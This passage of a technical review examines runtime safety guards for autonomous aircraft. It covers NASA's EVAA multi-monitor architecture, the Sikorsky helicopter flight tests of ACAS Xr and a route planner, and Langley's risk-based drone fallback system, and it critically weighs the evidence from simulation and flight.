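Picking the highest consequence is safe only if ranking the harms is enough to choose between manoeuvres. Suppose a faint radar return has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an aircraft on a collision course, while the drone has a 95 percent chance of hitting a hill unless it turns the other way. A strict ranking puts the possible death first and probably loses the drone. With the weights from the tower example, the expected harm is 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1, for the traffic and 0.95 × 100, or 95, for the hill, so turning away from the hill is much safer. NASA describes EVAA's decisions as based on risk, and a monitor could in principle report a lower consequence when the hazard is doubtful. But then the monitors' probability estimates would have to be right too, and the selector would be somewhat more complex.

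The tower example also shows a drawback of monitors that don't coordinate. A climb begun 690 metres from the tower would have saved the drone without breaking any rule. The ground monitor did not act then because a left turn was still available, and it had no information that the turn led into a no-fly zone. Skoog's plan for EVAA's second phase would partly fix this. The monitors would remain separate programs, but a flow of "non-viable maneuvers by consequence" would let the selection take account of the manoeuvres that other monitors rule out.

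Requests can also alternate. In the last row of the table, the geofence monitor turns the drone out of the zone and towards the hillside. The drone needs about 41 metres to turn parallel to the fence. If the hillside were only 30 metres beyond the fence, the ground monitor would take over and send the drone back into the zone, and the geofence monitor would send it out again. This would repeat until the battery ran down or a turn failed, even though both monitors were working correctly. OLIV's checks on persistence and progress look designed to detect this loop, but the drone would still need a safe way out of it.

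Like ICAROUS, EVAA depends on the autopilot to fly the manoeuvre it requests, and a forced landing also needs an autopilot. Splitting the fallback between EVAA and the autopilot makes EVAA cheap to install on existing aircraft, but part of the safety argument then depends on equipment that was already there.

### Many simple monitors or one

Skoog argues for separate monitors mainly because one program covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to guard. Hook and Skoog call such a program the "mother of all" monitor, and they expect several simple systems to be more robust and easier to verify than one complex system. Skoog also compares using separate monitors to the way pilots fly, checking the ground and then the traffic. On this view, weighing everything together makes sense during planning, when there is time, but is a bad idea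 in the last seconds before a collision.

The tower example is a problem for that view. By accounting for the tower and the fence together, a planner could do better in two ways. It could start a gentle swerve about 54 metres from the tower, pass it with 20 metres to spare and enter the no-fly zone by only 10 metres, compared with 72 metres for the reversal of course. It could also have chosen the climb half a minute earlier.

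Using separate monitors moves the complexity of the combined problem into the interactions between them. Skoog's diagram of the second phase has eight monitors, covering terrain, air collisions, separation from traffic, geofences, obstacles, weather, people on the ground, and privacy. These form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, any of which might conflict, and testing each monitor alone would not test any of these combinations.

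More monitors also produce more false alarms. If each of eight monitors caused a needless intervention in one flight out of 100, independently of the others, about 8 percent of flights would have at least one. A false alarm with a high consequence also takes priority over a genuine alarm with a less serious consequence.

Still, separate monitors are probably the right choice for a system that regulators have to approve piece by piece. An engineer can inspect a terrain monitor, replace it or add another beside it without repeating the approval of the whole system. Skoog told Aviation Week that his team could probably connect a weather monitor to the simulator in under four weeks. By then, the team was using the same collision-avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace. Sharing code leaves less to verify, but it weakens the robustness argument for separate monitors, since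 an error in the shared code could affect every monitor that uses it.

The planner for new routes is a sensible compromise because it can consider several limits together when there is time, and the collision monitors remain in place if it fails.

### The Traveler flights

EVAA's first phase was a project called Traveler. Its guiding example was a drone that responds to an emergency call by planning its own route and flying medical supplies to an injured person in the wilderness. In 2016, Skoog set two goals and planned a demonstration of each. The first, planned for early 2017, was to fly an autonomous system outside restricted airspace with a safety pilot watching. The second, planned for early 2018, was to fly part of a mission without a safety pilot or a radio link.

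The first demonstration called for a geofence, ground and obstacle avoidance, and a forced-landing system, all using data stored before the flight. The second was to add avoidance of other aircraft and in-flight sensing of obstacles.

In March 2017, the team finished the code and the simulator tests with real flight hardware. EVAA began flying on a small drone in May. The stated aim was to see how several monitors interact when they are not integrated.

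The most relevant result Skoog reported involved a conflict much like the worked example. The drone met a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, and control passed between the waypoint follower, the geofence monitor and the ground collision monitor. EVAA therefore handed over control between conflicting monitors in real flight at least once. Skoog's list of accomplishments includes neither of the two planned demonstrations, and he gave no count of attempts, failures or needless interventions, so the result is very little evidence of how often the arrangement would work.

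The flown conflict also involved only fixed hazards, which are easier to predict than traffic.

### Resilient Autonomy moves to the simulator

The second phase, the Resilient Autonomy project, ran from 2018 to 2021 and was meant to add the ability to handle other air traffic. NASA chose the HQ-90, a drone that takes off vertically and then flies on a wing spanning 14 feet 8 inches. It weighs about 120 pounds and can stay up for 12 hours or more. The plan was for it to detect traffic using radar, cameras, acoustic sensors and position broadcasts from other aircraft. It would also need to navigate for short periods without GPS.

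NASA divided the software into four builds:

| Build | What EVAA could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the sensors, without controlling anything |
| 2 | Fly an avoidance manoeuvre when a person threw a switch |
| 3 | Avoid terrain and other aircraft automatically |
| 4 | Use the forced-landing system, well-clear and geofence monitors, route planner and health checks |

With the second build, the team could command each manoeuvre at a safe height, measure how much room it took, and give the monitors an accurate model. The project was about to fly this build when California's stay-at-home order stopped it.

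The team moved the work to simulators in their homes. For a demonstration to the FAA and the Defense Department, software lead Ethan Williams flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while the others watched by video call. EVAA ran on its real flight hardware, received simulated sensor signals and took over when the aircraft was in danger. This tests the code and the computer, but only under the weather, sensor errors and autopilot behaviour that somebody thought to include in the simulator.

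The HQ-90 flights did not take place during the project. EVAA's later flights were on two Sikorsky helicopters, in 2022 and 2023.

NASA reported that in simulation, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones, and that its forced-landing system matched or exceeded the safety of a human pilot working by line of sight in rural and wilderness areas. The team also inspected some of the landing results in the field. NASA gave no figures for either claim, such as a risk ratio for the collisions or a success rate for the landings, so nobody outside the project can tell how large the improvement was or which encounters it covered. The landing result also does not cover towns, where protecting the drone in an emergency landing is most likely to endanger people.

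The project's summary, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), states that EVAA resolved simultaneous hazards with conflicting priorities and handled highly complex situations in a way that could exceed human ability. The project did not fly its aircraft, so these conclusions rest on simulation.

One monitor did later receive a test with published numbers. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, evaluated the ground monitor from version 3.3 of EVAA for the FAA, using a simulated Cessna 172. Across more than 60,000 randomly generated conditions, it protected the aircraft 98.45 percent of the time. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed in very mountainous terrain, where any aircraft has few ways out. The rate also depended on the manoeuvre:

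| Recovery | Protection rate |
|---|---|
| Climbing right turn | 98.78% |
| Straight climb | 97.65% |
| Climbing left turn | 96.61% |

The monitor's predicted path drifted from the simulated aircraft's true path in left turns, which probably explains part of the difference. The drift measures the error in the assumption about the autopilot. The Tulsa team had built the recovery autopilot themselves and tuned the monitor's predictions to match the aircraft, so an autopilot that matched the predictions less closely could do worse.

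The same team replayed more than 8,000 real Cessna flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, through the monitor to look for needless activations. The monitor activated at least once in 34.05 percent of the flights, mostly near airports and often while pilots were practising landings. Because the pilots had landed or flown on safely, these activations counted as nuisances, although a few came from errors in the recorded altitudes. Operators would soon switch off a system that took over on a third of ordinary flights. In EVAA, a false request from the ground monitor could also override a correct one from any monitor with a lower consequence. Loyd Hook, who led the evaluation, had also helped develop EVAA's architecture, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

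### AFRL's part and a later two-monitor flight

AFRL supplied much of what went into EVAA, though it was not the main builder. The terrain and traffic monitors derive from AFRL's F-16 systems. Researchers in the laboratory's program at Barron Associates had already argued for several fallbacks, and AFRL's Matthew Clark worked with Hook and colleagues in 2016 to apply this advice to light aircraft. AFRL was also a partner in Traveler and in the autopilot work that produced OLIV.

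Skoog nevertheless described the multi-monitor framework as unique to Armstrong. NASA credited the Office of the Secretary of Defense and many military services and commands for Resilient Autonomy, but did not name AFRL. Warwick reported in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA delivered a version of EVAA to several other agencies for possible use on military and civil aircraft.

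Skoog later founded Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which works with the drone software firm Shield AI on a similar multi-monitor guard. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) reports that in November 2025 they flew it on a Bearhawk 5 light aircraft with a ground monitor and a well-clear monitor. In one test, the aircraft turned left and climbed to avoid both terrain and traffic to its right. This is the company's own account of a single scenario. The test included moving traffic in a flown conflict, which had not been reported for Traveler, but one manoeuvre satisfied both monitors. The tower example is harder because the selector has to override one monitor.

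## EVAA in flight on two Sikorsky helicopters

EVAA flew on the helicopters as part of the Integration of Automated Systems campaign, which NASA ran with Sikorsky and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from March 2022 to October 2023. The helicopters stood in for future air taxis. The team called EVAA "middleware" because it connected NASA's experimental software to the aircraft.

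A modified Sikorsky S-76B carried the avoidance software. The intruder was a Black Hawk that can fly without a crew, although NASA always had pilots aboard. Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues (2024) count 23 missions and 71.7 flight hours in *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS*. The total adds the two helicopters' hours together and leaves out two familiarisation flights in March 2022.

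| Phase | Aircraft | Missions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | S-76B | 4 | 6.7 |
| November 2022 | S-76B | 2 | 2.8 |
| February 2023 | Black Hawk | 1 | 1.8 |
| June 2023 | Both | 3 | 7.7 |
| October 2023 | Both | 13 | 52.7 |

### From an algorithm to the flight controls

A command to avoid something passed through five stages:

1. A research algorithm chose a manoeuvre, such as a climb or a new route.
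2. EVAA expressed it as a four-dimensional trajectory, a list of positions with a time for each.
3. EVAA's coupler converted the times into speeds, the form that Sikorsky's software accepts.
4. Sikorsky's Autonomy Mission Manager turned the path into basic flight commands.
5. The vehicle management computer, which runs the safety-critical flight software, moved the controls.

The last two stages belong to MATRIX, Sikorsky's automation system, and ALIAS, a related system that Sikorsky developed with DARPA. NASA's researchers therefore had to connect each algorithm only to EVAA, not to two different helicopters. One software build held every algorithm, so the crew could switch tests without landing.

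### A guard around the guard

Sikorsky designed MATRIX to meet design assurance level A, the strictest. If NASA's software pushed the helicopter to one of MATRIX's design limits, control reverted to the level A flight software, so NASA could develop its software to level D. Although EVAA was built as a guard, here it was an untrusted controller, and MATRIX supplied the monitor, switch and fallback. On one familiarisation flight, the crew tested these protections by placing a waypoint too close for the helicopter to fly the resulting route.

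The arrangement made experiments quicker, but NASA did not get the full benefit because its own procedures treated even route files as controlled flight software and the team could not retune EVAA's speed controller during a flight. An air taxi that relied on EVAA to prevent collisions could not use level D software under the rule Nagarajan and colleagues propose.

The protections that Baccheschi and colleagues describe in MATRIX cover the helicopter's own limits and equipment faults. Keeping the two helicopters apart was a job for people. Each aircraft had a Sikorsky safety pilot who could disconnect the automation, and the main separation display on the ground used data that had not passed through NASA's software. The mission rules added these limits for most encounters:

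- The planned paths had to pass at least 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 feet) apart with 150 feet of height between them, or 0.2 nautical miles apart at the same height.
- At least one pilot had to see the other helicopter by 0.75 nautical miles, unless 500 feet of height separated them.
- The team stopped the run if the helicopters came within 0.25 nautical miles and 500 feet of height, unless an avoidance manoeuvre had begun and the gap was growing.
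- Within 0.25 nautical miles and 250 feet, the team stopped the run regardless.

The fallback for stopping a test was for the S-76B's crew to level off and radio their height and heading while the Black Hawk's crew opened a 500-foot height gap and turned away. The Black Hawk's crew did the manoeuvring because they had less to do. Disconnecting the S-76B's automation returned its pilots to mechanical controls, possibly mid-turn.

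### Flying two helicopters into a conflict

EVAA also flew most of the approaches that created the conflicts. Each helicopter circled at a set point until EVAA had calculated a common start time, then left for its starting position. Small timing errors mattered because the smallest planned miss distance was only about 600 feet. If two helicopters cross at right angles at 100 knots and one is three seconds late, it is about 500 feet behind its planned position, which changes the miss distance by about 360 feet.

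Wind made this harder because it changes the airspeed needed to reach a point on time. For the route-planner tests, the team prepared each encounter in 37 versions for different wind speeds and directions, then picked the closest match on the day (Nelson, Ballin and colleagues, *Designing a Flight Test of a Flight Path Management System*).

### Thirty-three encounters with ACAS Xr

ACAS Xr is the FAA's experimental collision avoidance system for helicopters and similar aircraft. It issues resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend, level off or turn. Rorie and Smith report this flight test, the system's first, in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*.

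The system has two configurations. The one for pilots on board warns them of traffic and then issues an advisory. The detect-and-avoid configuration, designed mainly for remote pilots, gives an earlier alert and shows which headings and climb rates would cause a loss of well clear, so that the pilot can manoeuvre before an advisory is needed. Its normal thresholds match the defaults in DAIDALUS. For traffic near an airport or in dense, organised airspace, it reduces the horizontal threshold from 4,000 feet to 1,500, drops the time threshold and omits the early alert.

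The team flew 33 encounters and discarded one because the S-76B had followed the wrong route. The average distances at the closest approach were:

| Configuration | S-76B's speed | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 90 knots | 0.5 nautical miles | 438 ft |
| Collision avoidance | 20 knots | 1.1 nautical miles | 222 ft |
| Detect and avoid, normal | 90 knots | 1.8 nautical miles | 389 ft |
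| Detect and avoid, normal | 20 knots | 1.3 nautical miles | 377 ft |
| Detect and avoid, near an airport | 90 knots | 0.09 nautical miles | 567 ft |
| Detect and avoid, dense airspace | 90 knots | 0.09 nautical miles | 671 ft |

No encounter was a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This is weak evidence about ACAS Xr, because the planned paths would have kept the helicopters outside those limits even if nobody had manoeuvred. The distances are better evidence, since with the normal detect-and-avoid settings the helicopters passed more than a nautical mile apart on average, several times the planned minimum. However, pilots flew those manoeuvres by hand, so the distances mostly show that the alerts were good and the pilots responded promptly.

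EVAA flew the advisories automatically in only about a dozen encounters. Rorie and Smith found that it consistently met the requirement to convert each advisory into a trajectory within one second. Its one mistake came when ACAS Xr withdrew the turn from a combined vertical and turning advisory, but the helicopter kept turning until the pilot noticed. The team soon identified a fix. A fallback has to end correctly as well as begin correctly, because a turn that continues too long can create a new conflict.

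Pilots found fault with some of the advisories themselves:

- In one crossing encounter, ACAS Xr turned the S-76B through 122 degrees, in the same direction as the Black Hawk was flying.
- Twice it changed a climb to level flight and then back to a climb, and the pilots thought the helicopters were still too close for levelling off.
- The bands marking unsafe headings tended to follow the helicopter round as it turned, which led pilots to turn farther than they otherwise would have.
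- With the smaller thresholds, advisories came at about one nautical mile, which the pilots felt left no room for a slow or mistaken response.

The test conductor stopped one dense-airspace encounter early because the automated response was not clearly sufficient. The Black Hawk was approaching the S-76B head-on and descending. ACAS Xr directed the S-76B to descend, then to level off while the Black Hawk was still descending towards its height. Baccheschi and colleagues thought the manoeuvre would have prevented a collision but might not have kept the separation that the mission rules required.

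The pilots followed every advisory during the flight tests. In an earlier simulation, they had rejected as many as 40 percent under some conditions, most often because the ground was close. The flight tests took place over water at 1,500 feet or higher, with the other helicopter usually in sight, so they don't show that pilots would comply at the low altitudes where air taxis take off and land.

Pilots took an average of about two seconds to respond to the first advisory at 90 knots but about seven at 20 knots, longer than the five that ACAS Xr assumes. These averages come from only two and three encounters, respectively. The crews were busier at 20 knots because they had to set up the encounters by hand, as EVAA could not reliably fly trajectories that slowly. They also had to accelerate, without a spoken alert to prompt them. In one encounter, a pilot who was busy with the set-up missed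 the early alert and waited for an advisory. In another, a pilot climbed towards the intruder by mistake and briefly lost well clear.

### Thirty-four runs with the route planner

NASA Langley's Autonomous Operations Planner looks for conflicts further ahead, up to three minutes away. Every three seconds, it compares the helicopter's planned route with those of other aircraft. When it finds a conflict, it tests more than 900 candidate paths and offers the pilot up to four: a sideways detour, a change of altitude, a change of speed, or a detour that also changes altitude. EVAA flies the path the pilot selects.

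To recreate a busy city, NASA moved a simulated future Dallas–Fort Worth to Long Island Sound, with up to 330 virtual aircraft and areas of closed airspace. The planner had to keep 1,500 feet horizontally or 450 feet vertically from all of them and still reach its destination on time. The team completed 34 of 51 planned runs. Ballin, Barrows and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Evaluation of a Flight Path Management System*, report these results:

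| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Checks for conflicts | 4,529 |
| Correct detections | 1,072 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Missed conflicts | 0 |
| New routes computed | 478 |
| New routes flown | 24 |
| Average computing time | 5.4 seconds |

The 4,529 checks are weaker evidence than they appear, because checks three seconds apart test nearly the same situation. The runs contained 31 separate conflicts. Ballin and colleagues state that the planner missed no conflicts and that none recurred, but they exclude two cases caused by known software defects. Every aircraft also shared its full intended route, so the planner, unlike ICAROUS, did not have to predict where the others would turn.

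The planner has limits as a fallback. The share of workable routes began to fall about 80 seconds before a predicted loss of separation. By default, each new route left the next 40 seconds of flight unchanged, so it could not help with a conflict less than 40 seconds away. Pilots usually had about 20 seconds to choose a route and would have liked longer. Their workload was highest when the team gave them 15 seconds and lowest when it gave them 40. An aircraft using this planner would still need something like ACAS Xr for late conflicts, but the team never ran the two together.

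### Two runs of ground collision avoidance

The campaign also tested iGCAS, NASA's ground collision avoidance software with several escape paths, in two runs on the S-76B. On 18 October 2023 the helicopter descended towards the Sound at 90 knots and an angle of 7 degrees, losing about 1,100 feet per minute. On 23 October it flew at a virtual wall 3,000 feet tall. The mission rules required a vertical buffer of at least 1,500 feet.

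Baccheschi and colleagues present the runs as demonstrations that EVAA could host the algorithm and fly its recoveries, but do not report recovery margins. Two runs over flat water cannot show how the system would perform in mountains or how often it would activate needlessly.

### One monitor at a time

The helicopter flights did not test EVAA's selector, which chooses between competing monitors. According to *Flight Test Evaluation of Automation-Induced Oscillations*, by Zahn, Patterson and colleagues, the final software contained four monitors, including the module that set up the encounters, but only one was active at a time.

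EVAA used a single, interchangeable monitor in these flights, so they did not test conflicts between algorithms, such as ACAS Xr commanding a descent while iGCAS commanded a climb, or the route planner directing the helicopter towards traffic that ACAS Xr was steering it away from. Baccheschi and colleagues list running several algorithms together as future work. The Traveler flights provide better evidence on this, though that evidence is limited.

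### Oscillations from keeping to time

From the first phase onward, the helicopters sometimes pitched up and down by 5 to 6 degrees about once every five seconds (0.2 hertz). NASA called this automation-induced oscillation, after pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot repeatedly overcorrects.

The cause lay in the conversion from times to speeds. EVAA looked up where the helicopter should be three seconds later and calculated the ground speed needed to get there. If the planned speed is v and the helicopter is e seconds late, the basic calculation gives

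v × (1 + e/3)

If the planned speed was 100 knots, a helicopter running one second late would get a command to fly at 133 knots, and one running a second early would get a command for 67. A helicopter changes speed mainly by tilting its nose and responds with a delay. By the time it has caught up, it is going too fast, so the next command slows it down and it falls behind again. Zahn and colleagues describe commands swinging between 40 and 144 knots within three to six seconds.

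Headwinds made the problem worse. In a 25-knot headwind, a ground speed of 133 knots requires an airspeed of 158 knots, above the S-76B's cruising speed of 140 knots. Once the helicopter reached a speed limit, it could not make up the lost time as commanded, and the cycle continued.

The team added a controller that adjusted the speed command according to the timing error, and tuned it between phases. One of its three terms, which corrects accumulated errors, did not work properly. Fixing it required changing the code and repeating the verification, so the team flew the last phase without that term. Ground staff also timed the helicopters' release from their circling points to allow for the wind. These measures reduced the oscillation but did not eliminate it.

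Accounts differ somewhat on how serious the oscillation was. Baccheschi and colleagues put a typical oscillation in the last phase at about 30 seconds and judged that it did not threaten safety, though the crew disconnected the automation in a few cases. Zahn and colleagues identified 64 events across all phases, with an average length of nearly 4.4 minutes. They may have counted a long series of swings as one event, but an average of several minutes suggests more than a brief disturbance.

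The helicopter also jerked sideways in turns, a separate problem with a simpler cause. Several times a second, EVAA sent the Autonomy Mission Manager a shortened copy of the path that started from the next stored point. The helicopter got closer to that point until EVAA deleted it, and the start of the path then jumped to the next one, about three seconds ahead. In a turn, each jump caused a jerk. The team eliminated the jerking by calculating a new first point for each copy, always about three seconds ahead of the helicopter.

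In both cases EVAA and Sikorsky's software each did roughly what its designers intended, and the fault arose from how the two interacted. Similar faults could occur with any guard that specifies a recovery and leaves an existing autopilot to fly it. Baccheschi and colleagues suggest using exact times only in the phases of flight that need them. Most emergency manoeuvres probably don't need them. A climb away from a hill, for example, has to start promptly and go in the right direction, but it doesn't have to reach each point at an exact time.

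### Wind, late data and a wrong altitude

Wind also affects the path of a recovery. A 25-knot wind carries a helicopter in a steady banked turn nearly 1,300 feet in 30 seconds. Traffic holding a steady heading in the same wind drifts equally, but hills and geofences don't move. EVAA avoided the drift by specifying paths over the ground, which required constant corrections. It estimated the wind by averaging over five seconds of steady flight. During a manoeuvre such as an escape turn, it kept using the last valid estimate from before the manoeuvre.

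Late position data caused more trouble. In June 2023 the S-76B sometimes received the Black Hawk's ADS-B position reports 10 to 45 seconds late or lost them for that long. The main cause was an error in how NASA's software read the receiver's messages, though the receiver was also a model sold for use on the ground. Two helicopters crossing at right angles, each flying at 100 knots, close by about 2,400 feet in 10 seconds, well over the route planner's 1,500-foot standard. The team corrected the error but used the Black Hawk's own navigation data, relayed through the ground station, for the route-planner runs. The planner therefore achieved its good detection record with data that an air taxi might not have.

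The same flights exposed a fault in the health checks. The radio link dropped out at times, and some messages for coordinating the two helicopters never arrived because EVAA did not keep repeating them. The displays could still show the system as healthy, so the team wasted time starting encounters that could not work. In service, the same fault would leave the crew relying on protection they did not have.

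The last problem came during automatic approaches to a simulated air-taxi landing site. On the first attempt, EVAA was supposed to level the helicopter off at 30 feet. The software had not allowed for an error in the navigation system's altitude measurements, so it treated the helicopter as higher than it was and did not level it off where expected. The crew could take over at once, and the team later raised the target to 100 feet. A higher target would not work for EVAA's forced-landing fallback, which has to bring the aircraft to the ground, possibly with no pilot aboard to correct it.

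## Fallbacks triggered by estimated risk

Safeguard, NASA Langley's geofence, responds to a drone's distance from a boundary, regardless of how many people are below or how long the battery will last. In 2018 Langley began work on a broader safety system for small drones flying over cities. It estimates the danger from several hazards during the flight and starts a fallback when the estimate is too high. Safeguard is one of its inputs.

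The guard runs on a small computer beside a commercial autopilot. It has three fallbacks, all standard autopilot modes: hovering, flying to an assigned landing site, and landing on the spot.

### What the guard measures

Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, give these triggers for the version that flew in 2022 and 2023:

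| Measurement | Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining flight time, modelled from battery voltage, current and temperature | Under 200 seconds | Land on the spot |
| Satellite navigation | Six satellites, or 10 metres of uncertainty | Land on the spot |
| Pilot's radio link | Lost | Assigned site |
| Distance to buildings and trees | Under 50 feet (15 metres) | Hover |
| Safeguard's predicted crash path after a power loss | Crosses the geofence | Land on the spot |
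| Risk of losing control | Depends on the people below | Assigned site, or land on the spot |

The first five triggers are fixed limits, and once a reading passes one, the guard responds as if the hazard were certain. Only the last trigger depends on both how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do.

### Estimating the risk of a crash

The likelihood of losing control depends on the autopilot's health, the motors and the wind. More than one faulty motor out of eight counts as a failure, as does ten seconds without a signal from the autopilot. Wind above 5 metres per second also makes loss of control more likely.

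A Bayesian network combines these readings. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its inputs. Ancel, Capristan and colleagues chose this method in *Real-time Risk Assessment Framework for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)* (2017) because small drones had too little failure data for ordinary statistics. Experts supply the missing probabilities, and live readings update the result.

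The guard then predicts where the drone would fall and estimates the probability of a casualty, meaning a serious injury or death. In its simplest form, the expected number of casualties is

E = ρA

where ρ is the number of people per square metre and A is the area in which the falling drone would hurt someone. The onboard version also allows for the energy of the impact and for people sheltered by buildings.

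Suppose there are 5 people per 100 square metres and the casualty area A is 6 square metres. Then the expected number of casualties E is 0.05 × 6, or 0.3. If the people are scattered at random, the chance of at least one casualty is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 0.26. If half of them are safe under roofs, the chance falls to about 0.14.

The guard looks up its response in a table, which Ancel, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, set out as follows:

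| Likelihood of losing control | Casualty probability under 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Land | Land | Land | Land |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Continue | Assigned site | Assigned site | Land |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Continue | Assigned site | Assigned site | Assigned site |
| Under 0.01 | Continue | Continue | Continue | Refer to operator or continue |

With a 0.1 likelihood of losing control, the drone in the example diverts when everyone is outdoors and continues when half are under cover.

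Because the bands are broad, the guard can divert a drone that poses less risk than one it allows to continue. A drone with a 0.49 likelihood of losing control and a 0.24 casualty probability continues, while one with values of 0.01 and 0.25 diverts, even though the product of the two values is about 47 times as large for the first drone (0.12) as for the second (0.0025).

### From an estimate to a command

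When several hazards occur together, a selector picks the most urgent fallback. Landing on the spot is the most urgent, followed by landing at the assigned site and then hovering. Unlike EVAA, which ranks hazards by the harm they would cause, this selector ranks the responses.

The selector also computes its own recommendation from the raw data and uses it if it differs from the risk software's. A separate monitor, built with a formal-methods tool called Copilot, then checks that the autopilot can safely enter the chosen mode. For example, it allows hovering only if the autopilot reports healthy navigation. The monitor never had to reject a command in flight, so this function was tested only in the laboratory.

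The software can act without the pilot, who sees its decisions and can override them, but some responses still rely on the pilot. Neogi, Young and Dill explain in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that after an early Safeguard warning, the drone holds its position until the pilot decides what to do. Hovering near a building likewise only gives the pilot time to take over.

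### Flights that only logged decisions

Before flight, the team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases. They narrowed these to 472 relevant failures and then to 92 distinct ones. The first run exposed a design error, which they fixed before repeating all 92.

From August 2021 to July 2022, Langley flew 61 flights with the guard disconnected from the autopilot. The main test aircraft was a Tarot T18, an octocopter weighing about 13 kilograms. It flew over an empty range with virtual buildings and crowds, so a wrong decision could not hurt anyone.

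On 16 March 2022 the drone flew a triangular route of about 1.6 kilometres. The team had adjusted the thresholds to provoke responses, including these:

| Situation | Likelihood of losing control | Casualty probability | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated high wind, people in the open | 0.10 | 0.31 | Assigned site |
| Same wind, predicted impact on a building | 0.10 | 0.00 | Continue |
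| Same wind, too close to a building | 0.10 | 0.00 | Hover |
| Low battery estimate, between two buildings | 1.00 | 0.71 | Land |
| Low battery estimate, dense crowd, geofence crossed | 1.00 | 0.83 | Land |

The first two rows show the advantage of using estimated risk instead of a fixed boundary. The second location had twice the population density of the first, but a roof would have protected the people there, so the drone did not need to divert.

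### Flights in which the guard took over

From July 2022 to October 2023, the team made 54 flights in which the guard could command the autopilot. The pilot could disconnect the guard with a switch. After each response by the guard, the pilot flew the drone past the hazard and reconnected the guard, so that one flight could test several hazards.

*Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes nine of these flights from spring 2023. In flight 97, the guard commanded two hovers near virtual buildings, a diversion to the assigned site, and a landing over a dense virtual crowd. In flight 115, it responded six times, to five virtual hazards and finally to a battery that was actually running low, which the ground operator confirmed.

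All ten responses followed the guard's rules, but they came from two representative flights picked for detailed analysis. The brief notes on the other seven flights describe less clear-cut results. In flight 98, some commands came late, and the pilot hovered over the last waypoint waiting for a landing command that never came. In flight 96, the drone began to land as soon as the pilot selected automatic flight. The notes don't classify each trigger as correct, missed or false, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

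Ancel and colleagues reported no significant delays or errors in the guard's outputs, and said the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases. The guard produced outputs at least once a second. In *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations*, Young, Ancel and colleagues timed an earlier version of the risk calculation at about 50 milliseconds with a simple model of the fall and 500 to 700 milliseconds with a fuller one.

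The guard checked distances twice a second, so a hover command could come up to 1.5 seconds after the drone crossed the 15-metre limit around a building. At 5 metres per second, the drone would use half of that margin before it began to brake, and at 10 metres per second it would use all of it.

The autopilot would also return and land on its own if it lost contact with the ground station. It did this five times across four of the nine flights. In flight 115, it did so while the guard was recommending no change. An operational system would need a clear rule about which of the two has authority.

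### Calibration and local conditions

A likelihood of 0.1 should mean that the drone loses control in one of ten such cases. The guard assigned at least that value whenever the wind exceeded 5 metres per second (about 10 knots). But Langley's own SAND competition planned to let drones fly in winds of up to 15 knots, which would be unreasonable if a tenth of them were likely to crash. The figure is therefore better understood as an expert's warning level than as a measured frequency.

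The flights did little to calibrate the likelihood estimate. To avoid damaging the drone, the team did not impair its motors or autopilot. In the active flights, they set a constant simulated wind of 8 metres per second, which kept the likelihood at 0.1 or more, so the response to crowds depended only on the number of people below. In the March 2022 flight, the likelihood reached 1.00 because of a battery estimate that, according to Ancel and colleagues, still needed calibration. That estimate led to four of the seven recommendations they reported.

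Population estimates also depend on the data available in each place. At Langley, the guard used data from mobile phone towers and from staff badge readers at building entrances, which few cities could match. In *Ground Risk Informed Operational Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Cummings, Ancel and colleagues (2024) used a related pre-flight tool to plan a drone inspection of the Golden Gate Bridge. The risk along the route changed with the time of day and the season, and a detour over buildings and water reduced it. The tool relied on past population data, so it could miss an unexpected gathering.

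The thresholds are partly conventions. A position fix needs at least four satellites, so the team added a 50% margin and set the failure level at six. The casualty bands divide the scale into quarters, which is no evidence that a 0.24 chance of hurting someone in a crash is acceptable. A regulator might choose a much lower limit over a school than over a warehouse.

### When the fallback adds risk

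Under the response table, the drone flies to an assigned site when the estimated risk is moderate, but lands on the spot when the casualty probability is highest. It therefore descends into the densest crowd. A controlled landing is gentler than a fall, but it keeps the drone above the same people for longer.

In the last row of the March 2022 table, the drone was 96 metres up. At an assumed descent rate of 1.5 metres per second, landing would take 64 seconds. At 7 metres per second, the return speed on the drone's checklist, it could first cross a crowd 100 metres wide in about 14 seconds. Crossing and landing would take about 78 seconds in total, and the drone had 120 seconds of battery life left when that flight's trigger tripped. Landing on the spot makes sense if the motors are failing, but it may be the worse choice when the battery is low.

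Flying to an assigned site can be dangerous because the autopilot takes a direct route, which may cross other crowds or air traffic. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) describes a planner that accounts for the risk to other aircraft as well as to people on the ground. It assumes that the aircraft can reach at least one landing site and that the wind is steady and known, but both assumptions may be false for a failing drone over a city. *PRREACH* (2025) instead computes controllers that keep the risk within a bound. The drone can switch to a controller prepared in advance for a particular hazard, or compute a new one if there is time.

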